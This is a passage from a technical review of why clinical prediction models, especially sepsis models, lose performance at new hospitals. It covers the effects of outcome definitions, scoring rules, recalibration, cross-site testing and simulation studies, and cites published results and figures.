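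A stronger test is to apply a method to data where researchers already know what changed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines real patient characteristics from eICU with simulated outcomes, so researchers know the true error at each target hospital and can check performance estimates against it. But the simulated outcomes follow a formula the researchers chose, so success does not show that a method can identify causes in real records.

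Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, came closer to a test with real data. They used brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres, on which seven experts had outlined the damaged areas. They first trained a model on one expert's outlines and tested it against another's. Shapley attribution gave 7.4% to the change of expert and 1.6% to the scans. When they moved the model to a different centre in a second experiment, it gave 6.5% to the scans and 2.6% to the outlines.

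The method identified the expected main cause both times, but the results varied widely between comparisons, with standard deviations of about 6 to 9 points. In the first experiment, it should ideally have attributed none of the performance drop to the scans. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that it attributed some because the experts may have outlined different sets of cases or changed their habits over time. The second experiment is harder to interpret because both patients and scanners may differ at another centre. The researchers call for tests on synthetic data with known causes.

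Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the most convincing example from hospital records in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup of patients has lost more than a chosen amount of performance because of a covariate or outcome shift. If so, it tests which variables could explain the loss. They trained a readmission model on data from an academic hospital and applied it to a safety-net hospital, where its accuracy was 6.1% lower. In a subgroup making up 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients, accuracy fell by 15.4%.

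SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers suspected that this variable might have a different meaning at each hospital. They looked beyond the model's error rates to how the data had been extracted, and found that the two hospitals' procedures differed. After they corrected this, the test for a covariate shift was no longer significant.

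SHIFT can still miss causes or suggest too many. In simulations with 8,000 patients per site, slightly more than in the readmission study, it detected a covariate shift 94% of the time but a harmful outcome shift in a small subgroup only 56% of the time. Its second stage keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small study may leave many variables on the list that did not contribute to the performance drop.

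We also can't tell from the correction how much of the 6.1% came from the extraction error, because an effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. To measure that share, the researchers would need to run the same model on the same patients with both versions of the emergency visit count and compare its accuracy.

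## Changing one thing at a time on real records

An evaluator can measure the effect of a choice by running the same model on the same patients twice and changing only that choice. The emergency visit count would require this, and the method also works for any other choice, such as how to define the outcome, which of a patient's scores to use, or how far ahead the model has to predict. Unrecorded differences between patients cannot explain the difference in results, because every patient is in both runs. Chance also matters less than in a comparison of two hospitals, since an unusual group of patients tends to push both results in the same direction.

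The effect may be larger or smaller for other models or patients. Changing only one thing can also be surprisingly hard.

### One model and three definitions of sepsis

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second Epic model against three definitions of sepsis. SEP-1 is the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, Sepsis-3 is the usual one in research, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The data came from 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, between March and August 2024. The model ran silently, so its scores could not affect anyone's care.

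| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 5.8 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC, all visits | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 across sepsis definitions, with the same patients, care and model. It was highest for SEP-1, although the health system had trained the model on Sepsis-3. The precision-recall score was highest for Sepsis-3, but a model that ranked patients at random would score about the share of visits with sepsis, which differs by definition. The model scored about 13 times that baseline for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event, the same order as the AUROC.

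Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the model's results under the three definitions were 0.15 apart. Two thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients met the surveillance definition. The model can easily rank them below a patient with sepsis under any definition, so including them narrows the differences. A hospital that tested the model only on admitted patients would therefore find that the choice of definition mattered more.

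Changing the definition of sepsis changes both which patients count as septic and when their sepsis begins. The score for a visit is the highest one before onset, so a later onset gives the model more time and more test results. The definition with the latest typical onset had the highest AUROC and the one with the earliest had the lowest, but three definitions are too few to rely on that pattern. When Dutta and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, SEP-1's lead over Sepsis-3 shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, which also suggests that timing contributes to the difference. A cleaner test would change only the onset time, using patients who meet both definitions.

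Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, set out to vary only the timing of sepsis onset, but this also changed which patients were included. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and organ failure but does not state which marks the onset. The researchers trained models on intensive care records from Boston with the onset at the suspicion of infection, at the organ failure, or at whichever came first. A neural network scored 0.856 with the first rule and 0.793 with the third. The study excluded patients who became septic within four hours of reaching intensive care, so each rule excluded different people. When the same patients were excluded under every rule, the difference fell from 0.063 to 0.012. About four fifths of the apparent effect of the definition therefore came from differences in who was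 included. The researchers also retrained the network for each rule, so the remaining 0.012 is not the effect on a fixed model.

A similar problem may explain an odd result at Mass General Brigham. Using only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the precision-recall measure from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes would happen if the restriction left out patients who never had a lactate order, because sepsis would be more common among the remaining patients, and those with sepsis would be harder to tell from those without it. Wong and colleagues kept patients who had no lactate order and, for those who had one, moved the onset to the time of the order. The AUROC then fell by at most 0.02 at each of their four health systems.

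Comparisons between studies are weaker still, because the hospitals, models and definitions all change at once. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review, found higher average AUROCs in studies that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. It treats the definitions as different prediction targets, and a lower score on a harder target does not mean the model is worse.

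### One score per patient or one per prediction

The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so evaluators must decide how to turn hundreds of scores into one result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares two ways of doing this on 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. All three hospitals used the version of the model that Epic had not adjusted to local patients.

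The per-patient analysis used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Its AUROC was 0.86. The per-prediction analysis used each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, at every hour of the stay, to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. Its AUROC was 0.62. At the same alert threshold, there were 6 false alerts for every true one in the per-patient analysis and 24 in the per-prediction analysis.

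The first figure measures roughly whether the model ever flags the right patients, and the second measures whether a score is informative when a nurse sees it. The researchers consider the first figure too optimistic because it uses knowledge of when sepsis began to choose which scores count, and discards earlier false alarms for septic patients.

The figure of 0.62 depends partly on how the Tufts researchers combined the predictions. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they only compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. Pooling all the hours can give a much higher figure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions made early in the stay are followed by sepsis, compared with 10 of 1,000 made late. A model that gives every patient the same high score early and the same low score late has an AUROC of 0.50 at each time, but 0.67 when the two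 are pooled, because sepsis is more common after the early predictions. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission. Pooling may partly explain why other studies of the same model, including those at Mass General Brigham and Wong's four health systems, found per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 or more with horizons of 4 to 12 hours.

Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first, to spare staff repeated alerts. When the Tufts researchers simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that a false alarm early in the stay often silenced the alert that would have come just before sepsis. A hospital's rules for displaying alerts can therefore change a model's measured performance even when the model stays the same.

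### From Boston to Berlin

The two studies above each stayed within one health system. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a model in two countries and varied the scoring method in both. The researchers trained a neural network on 67,056 intensive care stays in MIMIC, a public American dataset, and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Every hour, the model predicted whether sepsis would begin within six hours. The AUROC was 0.84 on held-out American patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

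They then changed when the test ended for patients without sepsis. A septic patient's scores stopped counting at onset, but other patients have no onset, so by default their scores counted until discharge or the seventh day. Onset matching instead gives each of them a stopping time taken from a septic patient. This lowered the American AUROC by 0.06 and hardly changed the Berlin one, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.11.

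About a third of the drop therefore depends on whether the test includes the last hours before discharge. Patients about to leave are usually stable, and the model gave them low scores, which made the American test easier. The same hours did not help the model in Berlin. The 0.06 is still meaningful, and the researchers prefer the version without matching because a model on a real ward keeps running until the patient leaves. Both gaps are correct, and a hospital has to decide which one describes its intended use.

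The size of the gap depended on the scoring rule. With a single prediction per patient, made six hours before the stopping time, the AUROC was 0.61 in Berlin and slightly above 0.84 on the American data, a gap of at least 0.23. Onset matching lowered the American AUROC by 0.14 and again made little difference in Berlin.

When each patient was represented by their highest score, matching raised the AUROC by 0.04 on the American data and 0.08 in Berlin. Patients without sepsis had longer series of scores, and so more chances of a false alarm. If each score had an independent 1% chance of crossing the alert threshold, 10% of patients with 11 scores, the median at MetroHealth, would have a false alarm, compared with 61% of patients with 93 scores, the median at Michigan. At Tufts, the researchers expected the opposite bias, because most patients without sepsis went home within hours. Whether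 using the highest score overstates a model's performance therefore depends on how long a hospital keeps its patients.

The outcome definition also differed between the two datasets. The Berlin data had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred an infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Only 74% of the septic patients in the American data received antibiotics for that long. Relabelling the American patients by the Berlin rule and scoring the model again would show how much of the 0.17 drop came from the difference in definitions.

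### How much of a published gap this could produce

The changes below all left the model alone.

| What changed | AUROC before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis, Mass General Brigham | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.09 |
| All visits, or only admissions from the emergency department (Sepsis-3) | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Per patient or per prediction, Tufts | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Sepsis within 4 hours or at any later point, Emory | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.10 |
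| Stopping time for patients without sepsis, American intensive care | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.06 |

Every difference in the table is larger than the average loss of 0.037 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found for intensive care models at new hospitals. One or two such choices could also produce a gap of 0.11 to 0.18, which is the difference between the developer's figures for the first Epic sepsis model and the model's average in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

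These choices can produce a performance gap, but they may not have caused the gaps actually observed. If a single team applies the same code to both hospitals, most of these choices are the same on both sides and cannot create a gap by themselves. They matter most when the two figures come from different teams, as when one is from a vendor's brochure and the other from a hospital's own test. We also cannot subtract 0.09 from the gap for the first Epic model and call the rest a real loss, because the 0.09 comes from a different version of the model, different patients and definitions that Epic did not use.

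Using the same scoring rule at both hospitals doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because a rule can help a model more at one hospital than at another, as the Berlin study shows. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the model's result was 0.03 lower at Emory than at Oregon when every score counted, but 0.04 higher when sepsis had to follow within four hours. Reporting the gap under several reasonable rules is a sensible precaution. If the gap stays near 0.11 under all of them, the scoring is an unlikely cause.

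### Repairing the model in steps

Instead of the evaluation, researchers can change the model a little at a time. They start with the smallest repair, allow more to change at each step and see which step recovers the lost performance. For a logistic model, let L be the logarithm of the odds that the original model predicts for a patient. The first two repairs are:

new log-odds = a + L (intercept only)

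new log-odds = a + b × L (intercept and slope)

Changing the intercept a multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. A slope b below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. A third repair moves the alert threshold and leaves the predictions unchanged. None of these repairs alters the order of the patients (as long as b is positive), so none can change the AUROC. Only a refit, which estimates a new weight for every input, can improve the ranking.

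*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* gives the results of each step for a model that predicts whether couples will have a baby through IVF. These are four of its terms:

| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second treatment cycle (compared with the first) | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
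| Sperm injected into the egg | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

The first repair changed almost nothing, so the overall success rate was about what the model predicted. The second multiplied every weight by about 0.75. In the refit, the effect of a second cycle stayed close to its original value, but the effect of sperm injection disappeared. An investigator would now look at sperm injection first, perhaps by checking whether the clinics offered it to different kinds of couples.

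*Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* gives the usual interpretation of the first two steps. A new intercept addresses a suspected difference in how common the outcome is, and a new slope addresses weights that the developers may have overfitted. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a formal sequence of tests for choosing between the steps, which starts by comparing the original model with a full refit and selects the smallest repair that fits about as well. With few patients, these tests will tend to choose a small repair whatever the cause. A refit also needs more data to work properly. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never did better than adjusting the intercept and slope, and it often needed far more patients to do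 as well.

### Four hospital trusts and COVID-19

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) made an early comparison of repairs for imported models in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*. They trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs at four English hospital trusts, then tested each network at the other trusts. They tested it unchanged, with a new alert threshold, and after further training on half of the new trust's training data. They set the thresholds to catch 85% of cases. The figures for imported models are averaged over the networks from the other trusts.

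| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in the test | 2,012 | 384 | 91 | 29 |
| Sensitivity, imported model as it was | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, new threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| AUROC, imported model (either threshold) | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, after further training | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, local model | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |

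At Portsmouth, the imported models missed a third of cases, and moving the threshold raised sensitivity by 12 percentage points. The models ranked patients only slightly worse than the local model did, so most of the problem was where their scores lay relative to the threshold. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity would have thought the models much worse than they were. Because the ranking stayed the same, the new threshold also produces more false alarms. Bedfordshire had too few cases to add much, as a single patient there changes sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

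The repair does not explain why the scores had moved. Rarer infection alone would not lower the sensitivity, so infected patients at Portsmouth must have scored lower relative to the threshold than infected patients elsewhere. They may have been less ill, or the laboratory may have used different analysers. The researchers' own preparation of the data may also be the cause. They assumed that hospitals could not share details of their training data, so before the first test they rescaled every input at each trust to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. This correction cancels the error of an analyser that reads everything too high, but it also hides real differences in how sick each trust's patients are.

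### Why a successful repair does not prove a cause

At hospital C in the first section, sepsis was rarer than at A, and dividing the predicted odds by four corrected every prediction. Now suppose that C's patients are exactly like A's, but C's researchers count only the clearest quarter of septic patients as cases and exclude the doubtful rest from the analysis. Of the 100 flagged and 100 unflagged patients with sepsis, 25 of each remain, along with all 100 flagged and 900 unflagged patients without it. These are the same numbers as before, so the same change of intercept corrects every prediction.

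The hospital should use the repaired model only if sepsis really is rarer, in which case the 20% risk it gives flagged patients is correct. If only the definition has changed, half of those patients still have sepsis, and the repaired model understates their risk. The hospital could not detect this error from the repaired model's performance.

Published corrections to models also leave the cause of the error uncertain. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a model of lung damage after radiotherapy kept its AUROC at a second hospital (0.718, compared with 0.708), but the actual odds of damage there were about a third of the predicted odds. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* reports actual odds of a long stay after aortic surgery that were about five times the predicted odds, with a calibration slope close to 1. A new intercept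 would largely correct either model. The second study lists aftercare, discharge policy and referral patterns as possible reasons for the longer stays, and a new intercept would work equally well whichever of these was the cause.

The other steps don't identify a single cause either. A slope below 1 may mean that the developers overfitted their model, but the noisy analyser described earlier would produce a slope of 0.67 in a model that was never overfitted, because it left a blood marker with two thirds of its proper weight. A refit can even correct a programming error without anyone noticing. If a model was built for lactate in mmol/L and the new hospital supplies it in mg/dL, every value is about nine times too large. The refit will give lactate about a ninth of its old weight, and researchers may conclude that lactate matters less at that hospital.

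A failed refit can also be interpreted in several ways. Paredes Cotoré and Fernández López (2026), in *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer*, tested a model that predicts which tumours will disappear completely before surgery. Its AUROC was 0.62 at their Spanish hospital, compared with 0.78 in an earlier validation. Adjusting the intercept and slope corrected the predicted risks but could not change the AUROC. Refitting the model with the same six inputs gave an AUROC of 0.60 after correction for overfitting. The researchers call the refit decisive. They argue that refitting would have raised the AUROC if a different patient mix had been the main problem, so the inputs themselves must carry too little information.

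That doesn't follow. Patient mix was the whole cause of the low AUROC at hospital D, yet refitting there would change nothing because the predictions were already right. The Spanish patients may also have been more alike than those in the earlier study. The hospital analysed only patients who had surgery, so it probably excluded some of the clearest successes, patients who avoided surgery because their tumour seemed to have gone. With 73 complete responses among 348 patients, the refit was not very precise either. It does show that old weights were not the main problem, which is useful to know before spending money on a local version of the model.

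### Training at every site and testing at every site

A refit at one hospital becomes more informative when researchers do the same thing in both directions. In a cross-site grid, they build one model per hospital by the same method and test each of them everywhere. The results for the invented hospitals A and B might look like this:

| | Tested at A | Tested at B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at A | 0.85 | 0.74 |
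| Trained at B | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Each row shows one model tested on different hospitals' patients, and each column shows different models tested on the same patients. A's model scores 0.11 lower at B than at A, but B's own model reaches only 0.77 there. Using B's own model would therefore recover only 0.03 of the drop, leaving 0.08. B's patients may be harder to rank, its records may be noisier, or its model may have had fewer patients to learn from.

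In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury from three German hospitals on data from all three. Each hospital stored the data that its record system sent to its own model during routine care, and the researchers later ran the other hospitals' models on the same data. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.942 for models on data from their own hospital and 0.863 on data from the other hospitals.

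A kidney injury model from a specialist heart and diabetes centre had the worst result, scoring 20.5 points lower at a hospital in Stuttgart than at the centre itself. The two scores come from different patients, so some of the loss may have occurred because Stuttgart's patients were harder to rank by risk. The average loss of about 8 points avoids this problem because it compares imported and local models on the same patients, as does the transfer penalty between Chicago and Boston. But the outcomes came from each hospital's diagnosis codes, so the models may partly have learned local coding habits, which would not transfer even if the disease were identical everywhere.

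The models in a grid also need similar amounts of training data. Otherwise, a large hospital's model may perform well at other hospitals just because it learned from more patients. In the COVID-19 study, Bedfordshire had 1,177 patients, while the other trusts had more than 10,000 each. Bedfordshire's models did worst at the other trusts, even after further training there. Drawing the same number of patients from each hospital removes this difference but weakens the larger hospitals' models.

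Samples from two hospitals can differ even when they contain the same number of records. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, took 1,400 clinical notes from each of two Boston hospitals and trained models to recognise heart failure. The model trained at Massachusetts General scored 0.927 at Beth Israel Deaconess, while the one trained at Beth Israel Deaconess scored 0.968 at Massachusetts General. The number of notes can't explain the difference, but the notes came from about 1,400 patients at Massachusetts General and only 428 at Beth Israel Deaconess. The researchers also sampled four groups of records at Massachusetts General, one of which was missing at Beth Israel Deaconess. Without each model's score at its own hospital, we can't tell whether the Massachusetts General model was worse or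 the Beth Israel Deaconess notes were harder.

Sumsion and colleagues also tested different groups of inputs on the two hospitals' combined data. Notes, codes and drugs together gave an AUROC of 0.968, notes alone 0.964, codes alone 0.646 and drugs alone 0.639. The model did almost as well without codes and drugs, but these results do not show which inputs lose their meaning between hospitals. To find out, researchers have to remove a group and see whether the performance drop between hospitals shrinks, as others did when they grouped or removed diagnosis codes. Replacing one group of inputs with another version, as the Michigan team did with medication histories, avoids the retraining that removal normally requires.

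### What researchers cannot change in a record

All these experiments vary what happens after the hospital has produced its data. Researchers can delete a lactate result to imitate a hospital that tests less, but they cannot add the result of a test that nobody ordered. They can reweight patients only by recorded characteristics, and they cannot find out how a patient treated in Berlin would have fared in Boston.

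In the Berlin study, patients received drugs to raise blood pressure in 43% of the Berlin intensive care stays, compared with 13% of the American ones. Berlin's patients may have been sicker, or its doctors may have been quicker to give the drugs. Either difference could have made the model less accurate, and would remain whatever definition of sepsis or rule for counting scores the researchers used.

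## Simulated hospitals with known causes

In a simulation, researchers can set how ill the patients are, what each test result means at each hospital and how common the outcome is, which they can't do with real records. If they change only one of these settings and a model's AUROC falls, they know that the change caused the fall. They can then check whether methods such as DISDE and Shapley attribution identify the right cause. Simulated data also need no ethics approval or harmonisation.

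### Building a hospital from a formula

Segal, Fieggen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Generalisation Gap*, describe software for this purpose. Other programs produce more lifelike records by learning to imitate real ones, but their users usually can't change one cause and leave everything else alone. The software by Segal and colleagues starts from a formula for each patient's risk:

log-odds of the outcome = Σ βⱼ × featureⱼ + Σ γₖ × interactionₖ + noise

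A feature is an input such as age or lactate, and β is its weight. In an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a high lactate might be more worrying in older patients. The software draws the weights at random from distributions the user chooses, then generates the patients. It gives more complicated interactions smaller weights so that they do not outweigh the simple effects.

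The user can then make the hospitals differ. A site-specific intercept raises or lowers the risk of everyone at one hospital. A site-specific feature effect changes how strongly an input is related to risk there. Suppose lactate normally has a weight of 0.8, so a patient two units above average has about five times the usual odds of sepsis. At a hospital where many patients have high lactate for other reasons, the weight might be 0.2, and the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

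Finally, a threshold at each hospital sets how common the outcome is. To give 6% of 1,000 patients sepsis, the software places the threshold so that about 60 high-risk patients have it. Random variation around the threshold imitates the uncertainty of diagnosis. The threshold can cancel the site-specific intercept, because adding the same amount to every patient's log-odds doesn't change which patients are in the top 6%.

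A threshold is only one way to make a disease rare, and a user who asks for a sepsis rate of 5% may not realise that there are others. At hospital A, the crude two-group model flags 200 patients, half of whom have sepsis, and leaves 1,000 unflagged, a tenth of whom have it. Raising the threshold works much like dividing every patient's odds of sepsis by the same number. If that number is four, 40 flagged and 27 unflagged patients still have sepsis, and the AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.73. At hospital C, where sepsis was about as rare, the AUROC stayed at 0.70 because the septic patients resembled those at A.

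Segal and colleagues checked that the software follows its settings by fitting logistic regressions to the simulated patients. The regressions recovered the specified weights, more accurately for larger samples and stronger effects. The software generated 10,000 patients at ten hospitals in less than six seconds. These checks show that the program works as designed, but not that its simulated hospitals resemble real ones.

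### Eight sites and one kind of difference

In their main experiment, Segal and colleagues simulated eight sites and varied only how much the feature effects differed between them. About half of the combinations of site and feature had a site-specific effect. The researchers drew these effects from a normal distribution and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 1.5. They held out 20% of the sites for testing, trained four kinds of model on the rest, and compared the AUROC at the held-out sites with the AUROC from cross-validation at the training sites. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

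Logistic regression lost very little performance at the new sites, however large the site-specific effects were. The three tree-based models (random forest, gradient boosting and XGBoost) lost more as the effects grew. Their losses rose roughly linearly until the standard deviation of the effects reached about 0.6, then levelled off.

Segal and colleagues suggest that the tree-based models overfitted to patterns at the training sites, which cross-validation at those sites could not reveal. They think the losses may have levelled off because the site-specific effects had a limited influence on the outcome relative to the main effects. Some levelling off was inevitable, because a model whose weights are useless at a new site scores about 0.5 on average, and making the sites more different can't lower the score much further.

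### The models or the data?

Logistic regression's advantage in this experiment depends heavily on how the researchers generated the data, so the result is not a general reason for hospitals to prefer it. A model can exploit a site-specific effect only if it can tell the training sites apart and give lactate a different weight at each. Decision trees can do this. An ordinary logistic regression gives lactate one weight for all patients, close to its average effect, which is also a sensible guess for a new site. It loses little there because it never learned anything specific to the training sites. A logistic regression with a separate lactate weight for each training site would be a useful comparison, since it might lose as much as the trees.

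A model that loses little performance at a new site can also have a low score there. On a standard dataset from the same software, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.884 and logistic regression had 0.833. XGBoost could therefore lose 0.05 of AUROC at a new site and still rank patients as well as a logistic regression model that lost none.

The formula that generates the risks may also favour logistic regression, because it is itself a logistic regression with some extra terms. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* warns that data with few inputs and no interactions can favour simpler models, while data with more inputs than patients can favour machine learning. One remedy is to generate the data in several ways. In *Empirical analyses and simulations showed that different machine and statistical learning methods*, researchers fitted six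 methods to data from real patients, then simulated outcomes from each fitted model, so that each method was tested once on data that suited it.

Logistic regression can become the least stable model when researchers simulate a different cause of performance loss. In *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, Gao, Mar and Chen (2021) divided 1,431 eICU patients with sepsis and 1,600 without it into two groups by blood pressure. They trained models on one group, with six vital signs as inputs, and tested them on the other. This was a pure covariate shift because the division depended only on the inputs.

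| AUROC | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation in the training group | 0.801 | 0.824 | 0.816 |
| Other group, no correction | 0.673 | 0.773 | 0.694 |
| Other group, best of four corrections | 0.707 | 0.791 | 0.715 |
| Cross-validation in both groups together | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.802 |

Here logistic regression lost the most performance and the random forest the least. Gao and colleagues explain that logistic regression assumes a straight-line relationship between each vital sign and the log-odds of sepsis. A line that fits patients with ordinary blood pressure can be badly wrong for those with extreme values. In the simulation by Segal and colleagues, the meaning of the inputs changed but their distribution did not, which harmed the flexible models more. Real hospitals differ in both the distribution and the meaning of their inputs, and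 when researchers moved conventional models between Chicago and Boston, logistic regression and a tree-based model lost almost the same amount of performance.

### Reweighting with and without an outcome shift

The corrections in the table give more weight to training patients who resemble the test patients, much as the earlier adjustment gave hospital A the same patient mix as B. The four versions differ in how they estimate the weights. The best version recovered 0.034 of the 0.117 that logistic regression could have regained. The gains for the other two models were smaller and could be due to chance. The correction may have recovered so little partly because the two groups had few patients with similar blood pressures.

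Gao and colleagues then created an outcome shift by keeping a test set's inputs and replacing its sepsis labels with ones from an unrelated model. The AUROC fell to between 0.38 and 0.39, and after reweighting it was between 0.33 and 0.44. Reweighting couldn't have helped, because the inputs hadn't changed. Labels unrelated to the inputs should give an AUROC of about 0.5, so values this low may mean that the new labels partly reversed the old relationship. In a third test, the share of patients with sepsis rose from 46% to 56%, and no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.006.

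These results suggest a way to diagnose a real performance drop. If reweighting the training patients helps, a difference in recorded inputs was probably part of the cause, but if it doesn't, the cause is less clear. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* reports that models generally did worse at other sites than at their own, and that correcting for covariate shift made little difference. The outcome risks may have differed between the sites, or the patients may have overlapped too little for the weights to work.

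Artificial changes can also be far harsher than natural ones. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) trained a model on eICU patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast to predict death in intensive care, then tested it on 10,827 patients from the South. Its AUROC was 0.879, higher than the 0.852 of a model trained in the South, so there was no performance loss to explain.

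The researchers then gave the model an extra, misleading input. It matched the outcome for about 90% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the South, like a code that staff in one region use for dying patients and staff in another use for survivors. The AUROC fell to 0.305, and seven methods designed to ignore such inputs raised it to 0.400 at most. When the input matched the outcome for only half the training patients, the model learned to ignore it, and its AUROC was 0.865. Researchers can therefore produce almost any drop by changing the strength of the simulated cause.

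### Real patients with simulated outcomes

A semi-synthetic study keeps the inputs of real patients and simulates something else, usually the outcome. The differences in age, weight and ethnicity between the hospitals and the correlations among these variables are real, but the researchers still know each patient's true risk.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* uses this design to study two problems at once. The new hospital's patients differ from the old one's, and the old hospital knows the outcome only for some of its patients, such as those whose doctors ordered a test. Researchers who want to predict a model's performance at the new hospital then have to correct for both:

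weight of a patient = (how common such patients are at the new hospital ÷ how common at the old one) ÷ chance that the old hospital recorded the outcome

In the two-hospital accuracy example, the model at hospital A was 90% accurate for low-severity patients and 70% accurate for high-severity ones. If A has outcomes for half of its low-severity patients but only a tenth of its high-severity ones, the accuracy estimate for hospital B, where high-severity patients are three times as common, depends on which corrections are applied.

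| Correction | Estimated accuracy at B |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| Unrecorded outcomes only | 86.0% |
| Patient mix only | 85.4% |
| Both | 78.0% |

Either correction alone removes about a third of the error or less. Even with both, the estimate is higher than B's actual accuracy of 72.4%, because the model was also less accurate at B within each severity group, and no weighting of A's patients can show this.

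The eICU experiment used a large hospital in the South as the source and three others as targets: one with younger patients and more African American patients, one with more white patients and one with older patients. The researchers simulated an outcome that became much more likely with age and slightly more likely with weight. They trained a random forest on 1,095 patients at the source hospital and kept it fixed. Then they hid about 70% of the outcomes there, gradually increasing the share hidden among older patients while keeping the total hidden roughly constant.

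The method that corrected only for patient mix overestimated the model's error at every hospital, and the bias grew as the hidden outcomes depended more on age. The method that corrected only for hidden outcomes was nearly unbiased only when the source and target were the same hospital. Multiplying the two methods' weights also gave biased estimates. The researchers' method adds a second model that predicts the error for each kind of patient, and it had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Its advantage in overall accuracy was less consistent, and at the hospital with older patients the results were too uncertain to identify the best method.

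The researchers then broke the method's assumptions one at a time in fully simulated data. Every method became increasingly biased when an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and the chance of seeing it, and also when patients with the same inputs had different risks at the new hospital than at the original one. The method can therefore predict a drop caused by recorded differences between patients, but a hospital cannot tell from these data whether other differences will add to it.

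The researchers also applied the methods to real outcomes that hospitals know only for patients who were tested, such as a high level of troponin, a sign of heart damage. The methods' results sometimes differed considerably, and nobody could tell which were right because the untested patients had no test results to compare them with.

### Causes the author did not think of

A simulator contains only the causes its author thought of. If a performance drop at hospital B came from an overlooked lactate code, and nobody had built miscoding into the simulator, every simulated explanation would be wrong. Other causes are known but hard to include. Segal and colleagues plan to extend their software to simulate test results that are missing for reasons connected with the outcome. Until then, it cannot properly represent a hospital whose doctors order lactate only when they suspect sepsis, and such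 ordering habits are one of the most important differences between real hospitals.

Segal and colleagues accept that their data may lack unknown correlations and rare events, but argue that the software complements validation on real patients, which they call the gold standard, and that understanding how models fail requires control more than realism. This is a good defence of some uses. There is little reason to trust a method for dividing a drop among causes on real records if it gives the wrong answer in a simple simulation, where the problem is easier, though a right answer there is only weak evidence in its favour. A simulation can also show that a difference in sepsis rates could cause a drop of 0.11, but not that it caused the drop at hospital B.

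### Fitting the simulator to real hospitals

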